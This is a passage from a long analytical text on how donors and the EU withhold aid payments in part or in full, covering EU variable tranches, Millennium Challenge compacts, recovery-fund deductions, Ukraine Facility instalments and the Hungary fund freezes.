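| The same, girls (%) | 37.2 | 40 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| Primary dropout rate (%) | 16.6 | 16 | 15.2 | 1 |
| Vaccination coverage (%) | 85 | 90 | 90.3 | 1 |
| Births attended by qualified staff (%) | 38.8 | 41 | 35.5 | 0 |
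| Medical consultations per person | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.334 | 1 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 8, so the Commission pays 75 per cent of the variable tranche. If the country was due €20 million that year, the fixed part would be €13 million, based on the average share of 65 per cent in programmes with both kinds of tranche. The country would receive that plus three quarters of the remaining €7 million, or €18.25 million. Each indicator is worth €875,000, a little over 4 per cent of the year's support, so the fall in the number of women giving birth with qualified help costs the government only that much.

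The scoring also works in steps. Primary enrolment rose by 2.4 percentage points against a target of 4.6 and received half the credit, as would a rise of 4.5 points. A government just short of a target therefore has a good reason to reach it, while one far from it gains nothing from extra progress that year.

The Commission reviewed 20 variable tranches it had paid by July 2004 and found that, on average, it had paid 71 per cent of the maximum. The gap between the most and least successful countries was about 8 per cent of the whole programme, and the Commission called the resulting incentive "real but limited". It had waived missed targets only where an indicator's definition was unclear. The penalty was therefore small but nearly certain, whereas the World Bank had rarely imposed the large penalties it had formally set for Kenya.

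The general conditions kept the old all-or-nothing design and applied to both tranches, so a government that fell out with the IMF over its budget deficit could lose the whole year's payment. In that case the Commission, like any other lender, had to decide whether to grant a waiver. It made graded deductions only for the targets in the variable tranche.

Some evidence suggests that governments responded to the deductions. One government revised its primary school curriculum and planned more rural health centres because it had missed education and health targets. However, only half of the countries explained in their reports why they had missed targets. The review did not compare these countries with others that received money on different terms, so it cannot show whether the formula improved schooling or vaccination.

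Paying by results also gives a government a reason to improve the figures rather than the service, a risk the Commission acknowledged. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors reported that about a third of the indicators it examined were so poorly designed that people could disagree about whether a country had met them. It also found that the Commission's checks on the reliability of the data were not always thorough enough. Vague indicators leave the decision to an official, who is under the usual pressure to spend the budget.

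### What an interrupted payment does to a budget

Budget support often helps pay teachers and nurses, who need their salaries every month. Benn Eifert and Alan Gelb, in a chapter of the collection by Koeberle and colleagues, argue that sudden changes in budget support are therefore especially harmful. Donors usually commit the money for a project at the start and pay it out over several years, but they can stop budget support from one year to the next. Finance ministries learn to expect less than donors promise and plan smaller budgets. Donors then see few funding gaps and promise less, so even a government that has done nothing wrong can end up with less aid.

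In another chapter, Oya Celasun and Jan Walliser compared the budget aid that eight African governments expected with what arrived, mostly between 1993 and 2004. The average error, in either direction, was about 1 per cent of GDP, or roughly a third of the aid. Shortfalls and windfalls nearly cancelled out, so payments averaged 0.14 per cent of GDP below the forecasts. The governments' forecasts of tax revenue were off by less, about 0.8 per cent of GDP. In recent years, aid had tended to fall short when taxes did.

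When aid was late or missing, governments mostly borrowed from domestic banks and cut their own investment. When more aid arrived than expected, they paid off debt, and Celasun and Walliser found no sign that they raised investment again. A delay can therefore cost more than the interest on the late tranche, which was small in Kenya's case.

Penalties account for only part of these errors. Mali received unexpected extra money after a crisis in its cotton industry, while Senegal's shortfalls followed delayed reforms. A rough comparison of causes is possible for Burkina Faso, where budget aid was still somewhat unpredictable between 2001 and 2004, mainly because nobody knew when the African Development Bank would pay. The Commission's variable tranche contributed little because forecasters could guess from past payments that it would be between 66 and 70 per cent of the maximum. A government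 can budget for a deduction like that more easily than for a suspension.

Eifert and Gelb concede that aid cannot be completely stable if it is to respond to performance. To soften the changes, they consider having donors commit money several years ahead and adjust it gradually, and having governments hold reserves. Suppose a government receives 100 a year and has saved 30. If its donor cuts the payment to 70, the government can spend 90 in the first year, 80 in the second and 70 in the third, when the reserve is empty. If the donor stops paying, the same reserve covers less than a third of one year's spending.

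I think of this as a good argument for partial cuts on the recipient's side, but it has a price on the donor's.

A government with savings can keep paying its teachers while it waits for the donor to relent, so a reserve weakens the penalty as well as reducing the disruption.

### How often donors suspended, and why

Molenaers, Gagiano and Smets (2017), in *Introducing a new data set*, counted 239 suspensions of budget support by 18 donors in 40 countries between 1999 and 2014. They included only responses to something the recipient had done, and counted each donor's decision in a given country and year as one suspension. In an average year, donors suspended about 6 per cent of their budget support arrangements, counting one arrangement per donor and country.

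Corruption accounted for 42 per cent of the suspensions, democracy and human rights for 35 per cent, and economic management for 23 per cent. The World Bank was the only large donor that acted mostly on economic grounds. Uganda, Mozambique, Tanzania and Nicaragua together received nearly half of the suspensions.

"Suspension" here includes ending budget support for good, reducing a payment and postponing one, and the data do not record how much money a donor withheld or for how long. In many cases the donor moved the money into projects in the same country, so the government lost control over it but the country's total aid did not fall. We therefore cannot tell from the 239 cases whether partial cuts work better than full ones. Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024) review the wider research in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* and report that nobody yet knows whether targeted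 suspensions are more effective than general ones.

More is known about when donors act. Molenaers, Gagiano and colleagues (2015), in *What Determines the Suspension of Budget Support?*, analysed suspensions by individual donor countries from 2000 to 2011. Donors suspended support more often when democracy was declining in the recipient country and when more donors were giving it budget support. They suspended less often when the recipient depended heavily on aid, even though Cheeseman and colleagues find that heavy dependence is among the factors that make a suspension more likely to work. Donors may hold back in these cases because a suspension would also do the most harm.

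### What donor officials expected of their own agencies

Swedlund (2017), in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?*, asked 114 heads of development cooperation from 23 agencies, working in 20 African countries, how likely their agency was to suspend aid after various events. These officials run aid programmes in the country where they work, so they are well placed to judge whether its government should believe their agencies' threats.

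| Event | Officials who called a suspension "very likely" |
|---|---|
| Corruption in a project the agency supports | 53% |
| Highly fraudulent election | 38% |
| Corruption in the government at large | 36% |
| Deterioration in civil liberties | 17% |
| Moderately fraudulent election | 2% |

The gap between elections with moderate fraud and those with high fraud may matter more than it first appears, because someone has to decide how to classify the fraud, and an agency that wants to keep paying can call it moderate.

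Officials might not admit that their agency would tolerate serious abuses, so Swedlund also used an indirect method called a list experiment. She randomly chose some officials to read four statements and report only how many were true. The others did the same with a list that included a fifth statement, that their agency would not suspend aid over political repression, including suspected assassinations of opposition leaders, as long as the government cooperated on the agency's main priorities. The difference between the two groups' averages implies that about 45 per cent of officials considered the fifth statement true. The estimate is rough because there were so few respondents, with a plausible range of 18 to 73 per cent.

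The estimate was 20 per cent for agencies that gave the government budget support and 94 per cent for those that did not. Swedlund attributes the difference to the fact that budget support implicates the donor in whatever the government does, which makes continuing to pay embarrassing. Agencies under a single development minister also appeared more willing to act than multilateral agencies, where several member states can block a decision.

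British records fit Swedlund's findings on corruption. Between 2006 and 2014, Britain's aid department reported 39 suspensions, of which only 10 concerned human rights or political governance. It also reported 16 changes that followed missed performance targets for budget support, but Swedlund leaves these out of the count.

Donors may suspend aid for reasons that have little to do with changing the recipient's behaviour. Research reviewed by Cheeseman and colleagues suggests that British officials generally doubted that conditions could force political change, but used them to reassure voters sceptical of aid. That makes a visible suspension more likely after a scandal in the newspapers, and a recipient government can learn little from it about how donors would respond to a less publicised lapse.

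### Uganda after a theft, Ethiopia during a war

In 2012 about $11 million of donors' money disappeared from an account held by the Ugandan prime minister's office. The government itself discovered and reported the theft. Donors then suspended more than $300 million in budget support, which left a large shortfall in the national budget. Uganda later repaid Ireland and other donors, and a court jailed the office's principal accountant.

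The donors therefore got the immediate remedy they wanted, but it is unclear whether they made corruption less likely. Uganda had already been through several suspensions, and the data of Molenaers and colleagues include five corruption cases there over the whole period. The penalty was also about 27 times the missing sum and followed a disclosure by the government, which gives an official who finds the next theft a reason to keep quiet about it.

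In January 2021 the European Union suspended aid to Ethiopia's government over its conduct of the war in Tigray, where blockades of food aid threatened mass starvation. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed did not change course. Cheeseman and colleagues note that a monitoring network reported famine in the region by May and that Abiy stayed in power. The fighting continued, with interruptions, until a peace agreement in November 2022. The military situation had changed so much by then that the suspension can hardly explain the agreement.

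Aid suspensions had achieved more in the early 1990s. When donors froze financial aid to Kenya and Malawi, both governments accepted within months that they could no longer rule as the only legal party. The 1991 freeze in Kenya seems to have led the president to act faster on elections than on maize policy. But donors broadly agreed on what they wanted, one-party governments were falling across Africa, and Kenyans were demanding elections themselves. Abiy was fighting a war that he regarded as a matter of the state's survival, and few governments would abandon such a war for budget support.

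A suspension can help the government it targets. Leaders may present it as foreign interference and gain support at home, or turn to donors who attach fewer conditions. A small deduction under a formula gives leaders less to denounce, though researchers have not tested this.

### The Millennium Challenge scorecard

The United States set up the Millennium Challenge Corporation in 2004 to avoid having to threaten governments after paying them. The corporation offers large grants to poor countries that are already relatively well governed, under multi-year agreements called compacts. The grants to the 20 countries with compacts by early 2010 averaged 6 per cent of GDP, and Lesotho's came to 23 per cent.

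Under the original rules, the corporation scored countries on 16 indicators in three categories: just government, investment in people and economic freedom. To qualify, a country had to score above the median of its income group on at least half the indicators in each category. It also had to score above the median on control of corruption, regardless of its other scores. The board had some discretion in marginal cases.

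The corruption test for Millennium Challenge grants is a cutoff applied before any money is paid. A country that scores just below the median gets nothing, while one just above it may get hundreds of millions of dollars, even though the index is based partly on surveys of perceived corruption and cannot reliably distinguish close scores. Because the cutoff is a median, a government can reduce corruption and still fail if its peers improve faster.

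Öhler and colleagues tested whether the rule led governments to control corruption better. They reasoned that it would matter most to countries a little below the median, which could hope to pass with moderate effort. Their main comparison was between 14 such countries and 48 other poor countries. For each group, they took the change in the corruption score from 2002, when President Bush announced the programme, to 2004, and subtracted the change from 2000 to 2002.

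The scores run from −2.5 to 2.5, and higher is better. In the group near the bar, the average fell by 0.12, from −0.79 in 2000 to −0.91 in 2002, and then rose by 0.09 to −0.82 in 2004, so its trend improved by 0.21. In the other group, the average rose from −0.66 to −0.62 and then fell to −0.65 over the same years, so its trend worsened by 0.07. The estimated effect, from these rounded averages, is 0.28 (0.21 + 0.07), and it was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

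This is the clearest evidence so far that a strict condition can change behaviour before a funder has paid anything, but the estimate is sensitive to errors in the 2002 score, which is both the end of the first period and the start of the second. If chance had made the 14 countries look 0.05 worse in 2002, the estimate would be 0.10 too high. An earlier study by Johnson and Zajonc found that candidate countries improved on the indicators in general, but found no such effect for corruption.

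The effect also weakened over time. The 14 countries gained another 0.06 by 2006 and only 0.01 by 2008. Öhler and colleagues attribute the decline to growing uncertainty about whether compliance would be rewarded, since the corporation's budget fell short of the $5 billion a year Bush had announced and its payments were slow.

### Ending a compact, in part or in full

The Millennium Challenge Corporation selected governments for good governance, but some later lapsed, and it responded differently to four such lapses in 2008 and 2009. After a disputed presidential election and a deadly crackdown in Armenia, it put a rural road project on hold and then dropped most of it, cancelling about a quarter of the compact. After disputed local elections in Nicaragua, it terminated roughly a third of that country's compact. After coups in Honduras and Madagascar in 2009, it cut about a twentieth of Honduras's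 grant and terminated Madagascar's entire compact, though much of Madagascar's money had already been spent.

The size of the cut depended partly on how much money was left to withhold, and it did not match the seriousness of the offence. Honduras lost far less after a coup than Nicaragua lost after local election fraud. Honduras was near the end of its compact and had already signed contracts for most of the work, and stopping that work would have left roads half-built and contractors unpaid.

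None of the four governments reversed what it had done to get the money back. Nicaragua and Armenia did not rerun their elections, the ousted Honduran president did not return to office, and Madagascar held no new presidential election until 2013. Losing part or all of the remaining road budget mattered little to a government whose hold on power was at stake.

In 2025 the Trump administration moved to end many of the Millennium Challenge Corporation's programmes as part of a wider cut in foreign aid. A government could not have protected its compact by scoring well on control of corruption, and other governments will know this when they consider difficult reforms to win a grant.

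## The EU recovery fund and the Ukraine Facility: a price for each missed milestone

With its variable tranches, the European Commission deducted a small part of a poor country's aid for each missed target. Since 2023 it has used a more detailed version of this method within the EU, with far more money at stake. The Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU created in 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic, gives governments grants and loans for carrying out national plans of reform and investment. *Recovery and Resilience Dialogue with the European Commission* (De Lemos, Loi and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the European Parliament, put the facility's size at €577 billion in January 2026.

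Each plan is a list of milestones and targets. A milestone is usually an event, such as a new law entering into force, and a target is a number to reach, such as 600,000 laptops for Portuguese teachers and pupils. When a government has finished a batch, it asks for the next instalment. The Commission has two months to check the claims, and a committee of national finance officials then has four weeks to give an opinion. The Commission bases payment on results rather than on what the government spent, so it doesn't ask for receipts.

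The law behind the fund allowed the Commission to suspend an instalment fully or partly, but for two years the Commission published no method for calculating how much to withhold. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, criticised the lack of a method, and its president called the method "well overdue" when it appeared, according to Delano's *Mind the gap in accountability*. The Commission introduced the method in February 2023 in its communication *Recovery and Resilience Facility*, which argues that a delay to one measure should not block payment for the measures a government has finished. A partial payment also keeps the rest of the plan going while the government fixes the lapse.

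### How the Commission calculates a deduction

The European Commission's *Commission methodology for the determination of payment suspension* (2023) starts from a unit value, the total value of a plan divided by its number of milestones and targets. A €40 billion plan with 175 milestones and targets has a unit value of about €229 million. If a country takes loans as well as grants, the grants and the loans each have their own unit value. The Commission multiplies the unit value by a coefficient that depends on the kind of milestone or target the government missed.

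| Missed step | Coefficient | Deduction if the unit value is €229 million |
|---|---|---|
| Final step of a reform, usually its entry into force | 5 | €1,143 million |
| Any other step of a reform, such as publishing a report | 0.5 | €114 million |
| Step of a large investment (over 10% of the grants or loans) with five steps or fewer | 2 | €457 million |
| Intermediate milestone of an investment, or any step of a very small one (0.1% or less) | 0.5 | €114 million |
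| Any other step of an investment | 1 | €229 million |

A government therefore loses ten times as much money for missing the last step of a reform as for missing a preparatory one, so it can't collect most of the money for a law just by drafting it and commissioning a report.

The Commission can then adjust the result. If a government promised to renovate 1,000 homes and renovated 800, it would lose a fifth of the €229 million, or about €46 million. If it renovated 950, it would lose nothing, because the Commission accepts shortfalls of around 5 per cent. For reforms, the Commission can reduce the deduction when the government has met some of the aims, and increase it when the reform is especially important. The method gives no percentages for these changes, and the Commission says it keeps a "margin of discretion", so a government can't always predict the final deduction, even though it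 can look up the coefficient in advance.

The amount a government loses for missing a step also depends little on what the step costs. In the €40 billion example, the government would lose €114 million by dropping the only step of a €40 million investment. It would lose at most about €2.3 billion by dropping a €5 billion investment with five steps, unless the Commission adjusted the figure upwards. The government therefore has a strong financial reason to finish the small project but a weak one to finish the large one.

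A deduction cannot exceed the instalment, with one exception. If a government misses a milestone on the audit and control systems that protect the money from fraud, the Commission suspends the whole instalment and all later ones until the government meets that milestone. The fund therefore uses partial withholding for most lapses and a full cutoff for those that would leave every other payment exposed to fraud.

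### Italy's €110 million

In December 2023 Italy requested its fifth instalment, worth €3.73 billion in grants and €9.03 billion in loans. It had missed a target to cut the average time between awarding an infrastructure contract and finishing the work by at least 10 per cent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on the partial suspension of the disbursement* (2024) divides Italy's grants of €71,779,623,788 by 326 milestones and targets, which gives about €220.2 million for each one. Because the missed target was an intermediate step in a reform of public procurement, the Commission applied a coefficient of 0.5 and suspended €110,091,448, or about 3 per cent of the grant instalment.

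The Commission could not tell whether Italy had met the target, because it found that the plan did not make clear how to measure the 10 per cent. Italy accepted the suspension and said it would ask to amend the target. The suspension was close to a false alarm, but it did little damage because the penalty was small. Stopping a €12.8 billion payment over unclear wording would have been much harder to defend.

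If Italy had missed the final step of a reform, it would have lost €1.1 billion. Four such lapses would have cost it €4.4 billion, more than the whole grant instalment, so a fifth would not have reduced the grants in that instalment any further. At that point a partial cut no longer deters further lapses, which is also the weakness of a full cutoff. The problem is likely to be greatest at the end of a plan. De Lemos and colleagues note that Italy's last request covers almost three times as many steps as its average request, for about one and a half times the money.

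### Six months to repair the lapse

After a suspension decision, the government has six months to complete the missing step. If it does, the Commission pays the suspended amount. Otherwise, the Commission hears the government's objections and then permanently deducts the money from the plan.

Portugal recovered its money. In December 2023 the Commission found that it had missed three of 47 steps, two in health care and one on regulated professions, and suspended €810 million. Portugal acted within the six months and received the remaining €714 million, as EU Reporter records. (The second figure is net, presumably because the Commission subtracts part of its earlier advances from each payment.)

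In 2025 the Commission suspended about €870 million of Romania's third payment over six missed steps, and Romania recovered less than half of it. After the repair period, the Commission paid €351 million and withheld €459 million, according to Romania Insider's *EC withholds EUR 459 mln under Romania's third Resilience Facility disbursement request*. One of the steps was a reform of special pensions, which judges and some other public servants receive. Romania had done part of this reform, and the Commission paid €166 million of the €231 million attached to it.

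According to the Commission's report on 2025, *The Recovery and Resilience Facility*, it paid 34 requests from 24 countries that year. The requests covered 1,174 milestones and targets, and the Commission judged that governments had missed only 11. It reduced four payments, suspending a total of €1,737.5 million: €869.8 million for Romania, €500.3 million for Spain and €367.4 million for Bulgaria.

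The same year, the Commission lifted earlier suspensions on three steps because Spain, Cyprus and Czechia had completed them. It lifted Belgium's because Belgium had revised its plan. Only Czechia lost money permanently, €16.85 million for one milestone. Most of the suspensions that ended in 2025 therefore ended because the government did what it had promised, but there were very few of them.

By the end of May 2026, 23 countries had completed all 56 of their milestones on audit and control, which were enforced by the full cutoff. The other 27 milestones belonged to Hungary, which had not yet submitted a payment request. But many of the milestones were administrative, such as setting up a database or adopting an audit strategy, and most governments had little reason to resist them.

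### Changing the plan instead of missing it

A miss rate of under 1 per cent overstates how well governments kept to their original plans. A government decides when to request a payment, so it can wait until the work is finished. It can also withdraw a request, as Bulgaria did in April 2025 before revising its plan and resubmitting the request in July.

A country can revise its plan to remove a difficult step before it counts as missed. The EU approved 50 revisions in 2025. Italy's latest revision changed 174 measures, including 20 that Italy described as no longer achievable and 134 for which it proposed a better alternative. De Lemos and colleagues found that 57 per cent of amendments since June 2025 cited "administrative simplification", up from 15 per cent before, and they question what that label covers.

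Far more money left the plans by agreement than through penalties. In January 2026 eight countries gave up part of their loans, which reduced the fund by about €74 billion, more than 40 times what the Commission suspended in 2025. Governments have to repay loans, so giving one up is a smaller loss than forfeiting a grant of the same size.

The European Court of Auditors has continued to find problems. Its *2024 EU audit in brief* gave a qualified opinion on the fund's spending for that year, approving it apart from certain errors. The Commission, by contrast, reported no evidence that any of the steps it audited after the 2025 payments had been incomplete when it paid.

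### When a government undoes a reform

Kenya took the World Bank's money for its maize reform and then brought the controls back. To prevent this, the recovery fund makes a new payment only if the government has not reversed the measures that earned earlier ones. In 2023 the Court of Auditors complained that nobody had defined what counted as a reversal, and the Commission published a framework for reversals that September.

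The Commission applied the rule to Spain in 2025. Spain had received about €627 million in its first payment for a reform of temporary employment in the civil service. EU Reporter writes that the Commission decided Spain had since reversed the milestone, so it deducted the sum from the fifth payment and gave Spain six months to put the problem right. This deduction was on top of the €500 million for two steps that Spain had missed. The Commission's count of 11 misses does not appear to include the reversal.

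The rule works only while the Commission still has a payment to reduce. De Lemos and colleagues note that the law specifies no consequence for a reversal after the Commission has assessed the final payment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for Member States on operational aspects related to the final phase* (2026), if the Commission finds a reversal after 31 August 2026, it deducts the amount from the final payment, up to the full payment. The government can still restore the reform until the day the Commission authorises the payment. From 2027 the Commission will follow these reforms only through its annual review of national economic policies. A government that repeals a reform in January 2027 can expect criticism in that review, but no deduction from the fund.

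The six-month repair period has ended too. Governments had to complete every milestone and target by 31 August 2026 and send in their last requests by 30 September. If the Commission now finds a missed step, it permanently reduces the funding after hearing the government's objections. It plans to finish its assessments by 20 November and must make all payments by the end of the year. The largest test of the method was therefore still under way in October 2026, since many governments had left a large share of their steps until last. Spain, for example, will have completed 60 per cent of its steps and received 76.5 per cent of its money after its sixth payment, according to Cyprus News Agency.

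### Ukraine's fourth instalment

The EU uses a similar system for Ukraine, which depends on outside money to keep its government running during the war with Russia. The Ukraine Facility offers up to €50 billion for 2024 to 2027, including about €32 billion to support a list of reforms and investments called the Ukraine Plan. Since the second quarter of 2024, each quarterly payment has depended on the steps listed for that quarter. Under a method adopted in 2025, the EU withholds the money tied to a missed step for up to 12 months, and Ukraine can collect it by completing the step in that time, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *EU to cut next aid tranche for Ukraine* (2025). EU member states have six months to complete a missed step.

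The fourth instalment would have been worth €4.5 billion if Ukraine had completed all 16 steps. It completed 13, and on 6 June 2025 it asked for only part of the money. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision establishing the satisfactory fulfilment of the conditions* (2025) set the payment at €3,286,218,317. Ukraine had not passed a law on the territorial organisation of executive authorities, reformed the agency that manages seized assets, or finished selecting judges for the High Anti-Corruption Court.

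News reports disagreed about the size of the cut. *EU ambassadors approve Ukraine Facility tranche with €1.5bn reduction* (Vysotska and Romanenko, 2025) reported a payment of €3.05 billion, while *Ukraine Facility's fourth tranche amounts to EUR 3.2 bln* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025) treated the Council's figure as an increase. Both numbers probably describe the same payment, because Ukraine had already received 7 per cent of its loan in advance, and subtracting 7 per cent from €3.286 billion leaves €3.06 billion. If so, the three missed steps cost Ukraine about €1.2 billion, or €400 million each. The 13 completed steps earned about €250 million each.

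On 22 July 2025, more than six weeks after Ukraine requested the smaller payment, its parliament passed a law that put the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutors under the control of the prosecutor general. The law therefore cannot explain the cut, though the cut looked like a punishment because it became public during the dispute over those bodies. EU ambassadors approved the money on 25 July, while the law was still in force.

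The dispute could have led to a much larger penalty, because all support from the Facility depends on Ukraine respecting democracy and the rule of law. A finding that it no longer did so would have threatened every payment. The text of the Council's decision dated 22 July states that Ukraine still met this condition. Parliament restored the bodies' independence on 31 July, after protests in Ukrainian cities and objections from European governments. The risk of losing EU money and progress towards membership may have influenced the vote, but the protests alone could also explain it.

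Under the 12-month period, Ukraine had until about the summer of 2026 to earn the withheld money. Like several member states, it also tried to change its commitments. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU Council approves €3.2bn tranche for Ukraine under Ukraine Facility* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Ukraine had proposed amendments to the Ukraine Plan, and that the government expected the Council to approve them by the end of September.

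Partial payment spared the EU a very difficult decision about whether to withhold the whole €4.5 billion over three reforms. The Council wrote that Ukraine's finances made it urgent to pay as soon as possible, so a threat to withhold everything would not have been very credible.

### Did governments leave the costly steps undone?

Putting a price on each step lets a government skip the hard ones, as the World Bank's floating tranches do. Several missed steps fit this pattern. Bulgaria lost part of its second payment in 2025 because it had not reformed its anti-corruption commission. BNR's *EC withholds part of third payment under Bulgaria's RRP* (2025) reports that it lost €149 million of its third payment over the same reform and a law on the accountability of prosecutors. Romania's unfinished steps concerned special pensions and the management of state-owned companies. Ukraine's completed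 steps included a culture strategy, an action plan for digital services and a roadmap on public service obligations, while two of the three it missed concerned corrupt assets and anti-corruption judges.

The completion rates in De Lemos and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. In all five countries analysed, governments had completed a larger share of their reform steps than of their investment steps: 77 against 45 per cent in Bulgaria, 76 against 58 in Italy, 62 against 50 in Sweden, 53 against 22 in Romania and 44 against 27 in Spain. This would make sense if the high price on final reform steps had worked. However, the rates count a published report the same as a new law, and governments can often pass a law faster than they can build a railway.

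Portugal is better evidence that the deductions can get a reluctant government to act, because it completed its reforms of health care and the professions after the Commission had withheld the money. Romania also carried out part of its pension reform. The Commission later found that Romania had completed all 62 steps in its fourth request, though Romania had revised its plan in the meantime.

Looking only at missed steps may make the pattern look stronger than it is, because governments are most likely to miss the steps they find hardest. To tell whether the price changed their behaviour, we would need to know how many hard reforms they would have carried out without it, but every member state received money on the same terms, so there is no comparison group.

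## Hungary, 2022 to 2026: billions withheld, and later released

The recovery fund's deductions were small for most countries because their governments completed nearly every step. Hungary could get no regular payment from the fund until it met 27 conditions on corruption, the courts and auditing. It never met them all under Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister for 16 years until 2026. The EU also withheld much of Hungary's cohesion money, which helps poorer regions catch up. *Freezing EU funds* (Csaky, 2025) put the total at €32 billion, roughly 16 per cent of Hungary's GDP.

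### Three instruments at once

The EU withheld this money under three laws. The conditionality regulation of 2020 allows it to suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council, where national ministers vote, decides by qualified majority. In December 2022 the Council suspended 55 per cent of the funding for three cohesion programmes, or about €6.3 billion.

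Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones" in its recovery plan before it could receive more than an advance of about €0.8 billion. Csaky counts 21 on corruption, four on judicial independence and two on audit and control. Missing any one of them would have blocked further payments, even if Hungary had built every railway line in the plan.

The third law, the Common Provisions Regulation, sets the rules for cohesion money and some smaller funds. Its "enabling conditions" require a country to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when spending the money. In late 2022 the Commission found problems with Hungary's courts, academic freedom, asylum system and treatment of LGBT people, and withheld all €21.9 billion available under these funds. But the Commission could release the money in blocks as Hungary met each condition, much as the World Bank did with floating tranches.

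| Instrument | Money withheld from late 2022 | Partial or full | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | €6.3 billion | Partial, at 55 per cent of three programmes | €4.2 billion freed, the rest lost or moved elsewhere |
| 27 recovery milestones | €10.4 billion | Full, except for the advance | Commission accepts 126 of all 127 steps in a €10 billion request |
| Enabling conditions | €21.9 billion, including the €6.3 billion above | Full at first, then released in blocks | €10.2 billion freed in 2023, at least €2.2 billion still blocked |

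The €6.3 billion appears twice because two laws blocked it at the same time. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim*, a legal study of the releases, calls this money "double-frozen".

### How the Council arrived at 55 per cent

The Commission's 2018 proposal would have let the EU suspend money over general failings in the rule of law. The final regulation covers only breaches that affect the EU budget, or seriously risk affecting it, in a "sufficiently direct way". It would therefore largely not apply to a government that attacks the free press but awards public contracts honestly. Any measure must also be proportionate to the risk to the budget.

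The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) applies this test to Hungary. It covers programmes for the environment, transport and local development because Hungary was likely to spend 85 to 90 per cent of that money through public procurement, where the Commission had found the worst problems. An unusually high number of tenders had only one bidder. A study of more than 270,000 contracts from 2005 to 2021 supported the Commission's concern that companies with ties to the ruling party were increasingly likely to win.

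The Commission estimated that 70 per cent of the programmes' money would be at risk if Hungary did nothing. After Hungary promised 17 remedies, the Commission lowered its estimate only to 65 per cent, because Hungary had yet to write most of them into law. The Commission valued a suspension of that size at about €7.5 billion in slides on the Council of the European Union's website.

Hungary then had until 19 November 2022 to take the first steps on 13 of the remedies. The Council found eight of the 13 satisfactory but saw weaknesses in the other five, which included the most important ones. A new Integrity Authority was supposed to detect fraud, but it had no power to verify ministers' asset declarations. Judges could overrule a prosecutor who dropped a corruption case, but nothing ensured that the prosecutor would follow the ruling. The Council set the suspension at 55 per cent, which it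 called a "reasonable approximation" of the risk.

No formula connects the eight completed remedies with the ten-percentage-point reduction in the share of funds withheld. Still, the reduction was worth about €1.2 billion to Hungary, so the country gained from partial compliance in 2022. The Council had judged the remedies as one package, and the share then stayed at 55 per cent until October 2026. A partial cut of this kind gives a government little reason to fix one more defect unless it intends to fix nearly all of them.

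The same decision fully cut off one group of recipients. Orbán's government had moved about two thirds of the country's public universities into public interest trusts, whose boards could include senior politicians. The Council barred the Commission from making any new commitments to these trusts or their universities, which shut students and researchers out of the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research fund. The students and researchers could not change the rules on board membership that led to the cutoff.

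The Council tried to limit such harm in the three cohesion programmes. Hungary could start the programmes and had to keep paying their beneficiaries. It could also recover all the suspended money if it fully remedied the situation within two years.

### The release of December 2023

In May 2023 Hungary passed judicial reforms. On 13 December the Commission decided that they satisfied the enabling condition on the courts and released €10.2 billion. The same day, it found that the risk to the EU budget from corruption had not changed, and left the €6.3 billion suspended. The findings are compatible in principle, because one concerned judges and the other procurement and prosecutors.

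The timing made many people doubt the first finding. EU leaders were due to decide on 14 and 15 December whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. The decision required unanimity, and Orbán had threatened to block it. He left the room during the vote, and the other leaders approved the talks. Orbán had denied linking the vote to the funds, but the European Parliament suspected a deal and asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the release.

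Hungarian civil society groups, including the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, also criticised the substance of the reforms. Csaky quotes the groups as calling them "makeshift solutions". The Commission said it had received sufficient guarantees of judicial independence, but it never published the decision.

In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court, proposed in a non-binding opinion that it annul the release. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* explains her view that the Commission has discretion when it decides what a government must do, but in principle none when it judges whether the government has done it. She also argued that Hungary had not fixed the problems in practice, and that the Commission had given inadequate reasons and ignored a new "sovereignty law" it already knew about.

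Hungary had more leverage over the EU than aid recipients usually have over donors. It had a vote on sanctions, enlargement and support for Ukraine, whereas Kenya could not veto the World Bank's other business. Withholding Hungary's money could harm the EU far more than the missed reforms would, which made the threat less credible. The same study cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2025 that the Commission planned to release another €550 million to win Hungary's support for sanctions on Russian energy.

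### Two years of losses

Little changed in 2024 and 2025. In February 2025 the EU was still withholding about €19 billion. Under EU budget rules, a country has to draw on its cohesion money within about two years or lose a proportionate amount. Hungary permanently lost €1.04 billion of the withheld money at the end of 2024, and Csaky expected it to lose about the same amount a year later if it did not meet the conditions.

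By October 2026, Hungary could still recover only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) attributes the gap to money that Hungary had lost or reallocated. Two annual losses of €1.04 billion would account for almost all of the €2.1 billion gap.

The partial suspension therefore did more lasting damage than the full cutoff. Hungary lost up to a third of the money that the Council had suspended under the conditionality regulation, while nearly all the recovery money remained available until the fund's final deadline in August 2026. The expiry dates also provide limited evidence about deterrence, because Orbán's government had seen by the end of 2024 that the losses were real and still let the next deadline pass.

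In 2024 the Court of Justice also ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for breaking EU asylum law, plus €1 million a day until it complied. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. The total had reached €443 million by February 2025. Orbán's government seems to have treated the fine as the price of a policy it wanted to keep, much as the parents in Haifa treated theirs.

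One reason may be that the suspensions did not hurt Hungary's budget at first. Hungary could still spend money from the EU's previous seven-year budget until the end of 2023. The Commission released the €10.2 billion just before that money ran out, so, according to Csaky, Hungary did not suffer a fiscal squeeze. The suspensions, though large, therefore put little pressure on the government while it was deciding how to respond.

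### A new government in 2026

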